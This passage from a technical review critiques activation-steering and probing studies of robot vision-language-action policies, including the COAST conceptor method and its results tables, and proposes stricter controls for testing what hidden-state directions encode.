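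Häon and colleagues chose groups of vectors related to a concept and set their activations to a fixed value to test the effect on behaviour. In OpenVLA, on LIBERO-Long, "fast" groups made the gripper move 27.7% further on average than "slow" groups, and all ten matched comparisons were statistically significant. But distance moved would also rise if the arm became erratic, and the comparison doesn't show what effect random vectors would have. Another group, labelled "up", had little effect in the first half of the network and much more in the second. The researchers measured this effect along the Y axis but do not state that the axis is vertical.

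Their real-robot tests did include random vectors. They fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 recordings of a UR5 arm carrying a toy penguin at different heights, and on 120 recordings of it carrying a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Over ten rollouts per condition, activating six "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, while random vectors made little difference. Adding "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect. The "high" vectors barely changed the arm's height.

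The speed test gave the same one-sided result, since "slow" reduced the predicted movement and "fast" did little. The robot carried out only the unsteered actions, which the researchers compared with what the steered versions would have done next, so no steered version had to complete the task.

The labels are also imprecise. Three of the six "slow" vectors mainly make words such as "safe" and "safety" more likely. One of the others has four action tokens among its top ten entries, alongside "slow" and "slowly". Raising that vector directly makes particular motor commands more likely, so the arm might slow down even if nothing in the model links the word to the movement. To test this, a researcher could remove the action-token part of each vector and see whether the rest still slows the arm.

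### Steering towards success

The label can be a whole outcome rather than a word. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered policies towards hidden states typical of successful rollouts. They collected 15 rollouts per task and read one layer of the network that generates the actions. For the successes and the failures separately, they computed a matrix called a conceptor,

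$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

where $R$ is the covariance of the hidden states, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a setting. A conceptor keeps directions along which the hidden states vary a lot and shrinks the others. With $\alpha = 1$, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%.

COAST combines the two conceptors so that a direction scores highly if it varies in successes but not in failures. If the success conceptor keeps 90% of a direction and the failure conceptor 20%, the combined value is 0.73. If both keep 90%, it is 0.10. The policy's hidden states then pass through the gate

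$$M = (1-\beta)I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}},$$

in which $C_{\text{steer}}$ is the combined matrix and $\beta$ the strength. With $\beta = 0.1$, a direction with a combined value of 1 stays as it is and one with a value of 0 shrinks by 10%.

The table shows average success with one gate for all refinement or generation steps and with a separate gate for each step. Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a VLM.

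| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | One gate | Gate for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 76% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 (nine tasks) | 62% | 84% | 84% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (26 tasks) | 57% | 81% | 82% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (27 tasks) | 57% | 70% | 67% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 45% | 46% |

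In real-robot tests on three tasks, with 15 trials each, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points. The LIBERO and MetaWorld tests used early training checkpoints because fully trained policies fail too rarely to provide enough examples of failure. A fully trained π0.5 would therefore have much less room to improve on those benchmarks.

The gains in simulation may also be somewhat too high. Miao and colleagues say they tested each setting on 30 new rollouts, but all 30 steered success rates for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 are multiples of 1/15, which is very unlikely unless each came from 15 rollouts. According to the caption for π0.5's MetaWorld results, each number is the best of several settings. If the researchers chose the best setting on the test rollouts, luck could account for some of the gain.

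The most useful control is a gate that shrinks random directions by the same amounts as COAST. Averaged over 26 MetaWorld tasks, it lowered π0.5's success rate by 3 points, while COAST raised it by 22, so an arbitrary gate of this shape is unlikely to produce COAST's gain. But the random gate raised success on nine of the ten tasks that the paper lists individually, and the average over those ten rose from 36% to 61%. It must therefore have lowered success considerably, on average, on the other 16. An improvement on one task is poor evidence that the directions a gate shrinks are meaningful.

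Miao and colleagues also tried suppressing only the failure directions on four tasks that π0-FAST had failed in all 16 attempts. The success rate rose to 38%, 12% and 6% on three of the tasks and stayed at zero on the fourth. The 6% is a single success, so only the 38% is a substantial improvement.

The ICML 2026 abstract of *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* concludes that current VLAs have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve it when they generate actions. The experiments don't establish this. Successful rollouts reach later stages of a task, such as carrying a mug to a plate, while many failures stall beside the mug. The directions along which hidden states vary more in successes may therefore reflect the arm's position or the stage of the task. Strengthening these directions relative to the rest might make the arm less hesitant without retrieving any knowledge.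 The 15 labelled rollouts also add information the policy didn't have about which of its movements work.

The same problem arises when a robot uses a probe's score to help choose among candidate actions. A higher success rate shows that the intervention is useful, but a direction labelled "success" could raise the rate by changing speed, steadiness or grip. Testing the label requires a more specific prediction than success. For instance, if a direction represents the mug's location, changing the represented location should move the robot's reach by a matching distance, even when that makes the robot miss.

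### Combining probe, control and intervention

To show that π0.5 uses the milk's position, researchers would first need a linear probe on the model's hidden states that passes the earlier test, in which the milk and the ketchup swap places. A second linear probe, trained on plain image features joined to the word vectors, should fail the same test. If the second probe also passes, the first may not be reading anything that π0.5 computed.

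They could then replace the states that the probe reads with those from a run that has the same image and starting noise but an instruction that names the ketchup instead of the milk. If the action depends on these states, the arm should head for the ketchup. It should still head for the milk if the states are instead changed randomly by an equal amount, or replaced with those from a run whose instruction requests the milk in different words. Changing the states to shift the probe's reading by 5 cm should move the reach by roughly 5 cm in the same direction, and the changed states should stay within their usual range.

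Removing the position from the hidden states should make the robot worse at choosing the milk without affecting how it moves and grips. A newly trained probe should be unable to recover the position. The researchers would have to repeat these tests in full rollouts, because the policy could restore the position from each new camera image.

Mixed results would support narrower claims. If the replacement redirects the arm but removal has no effect, the policy can respond to these states but probably has another copy of the position. If removal damages every movement equally, the direction probably encodes something more general than the milk's position.
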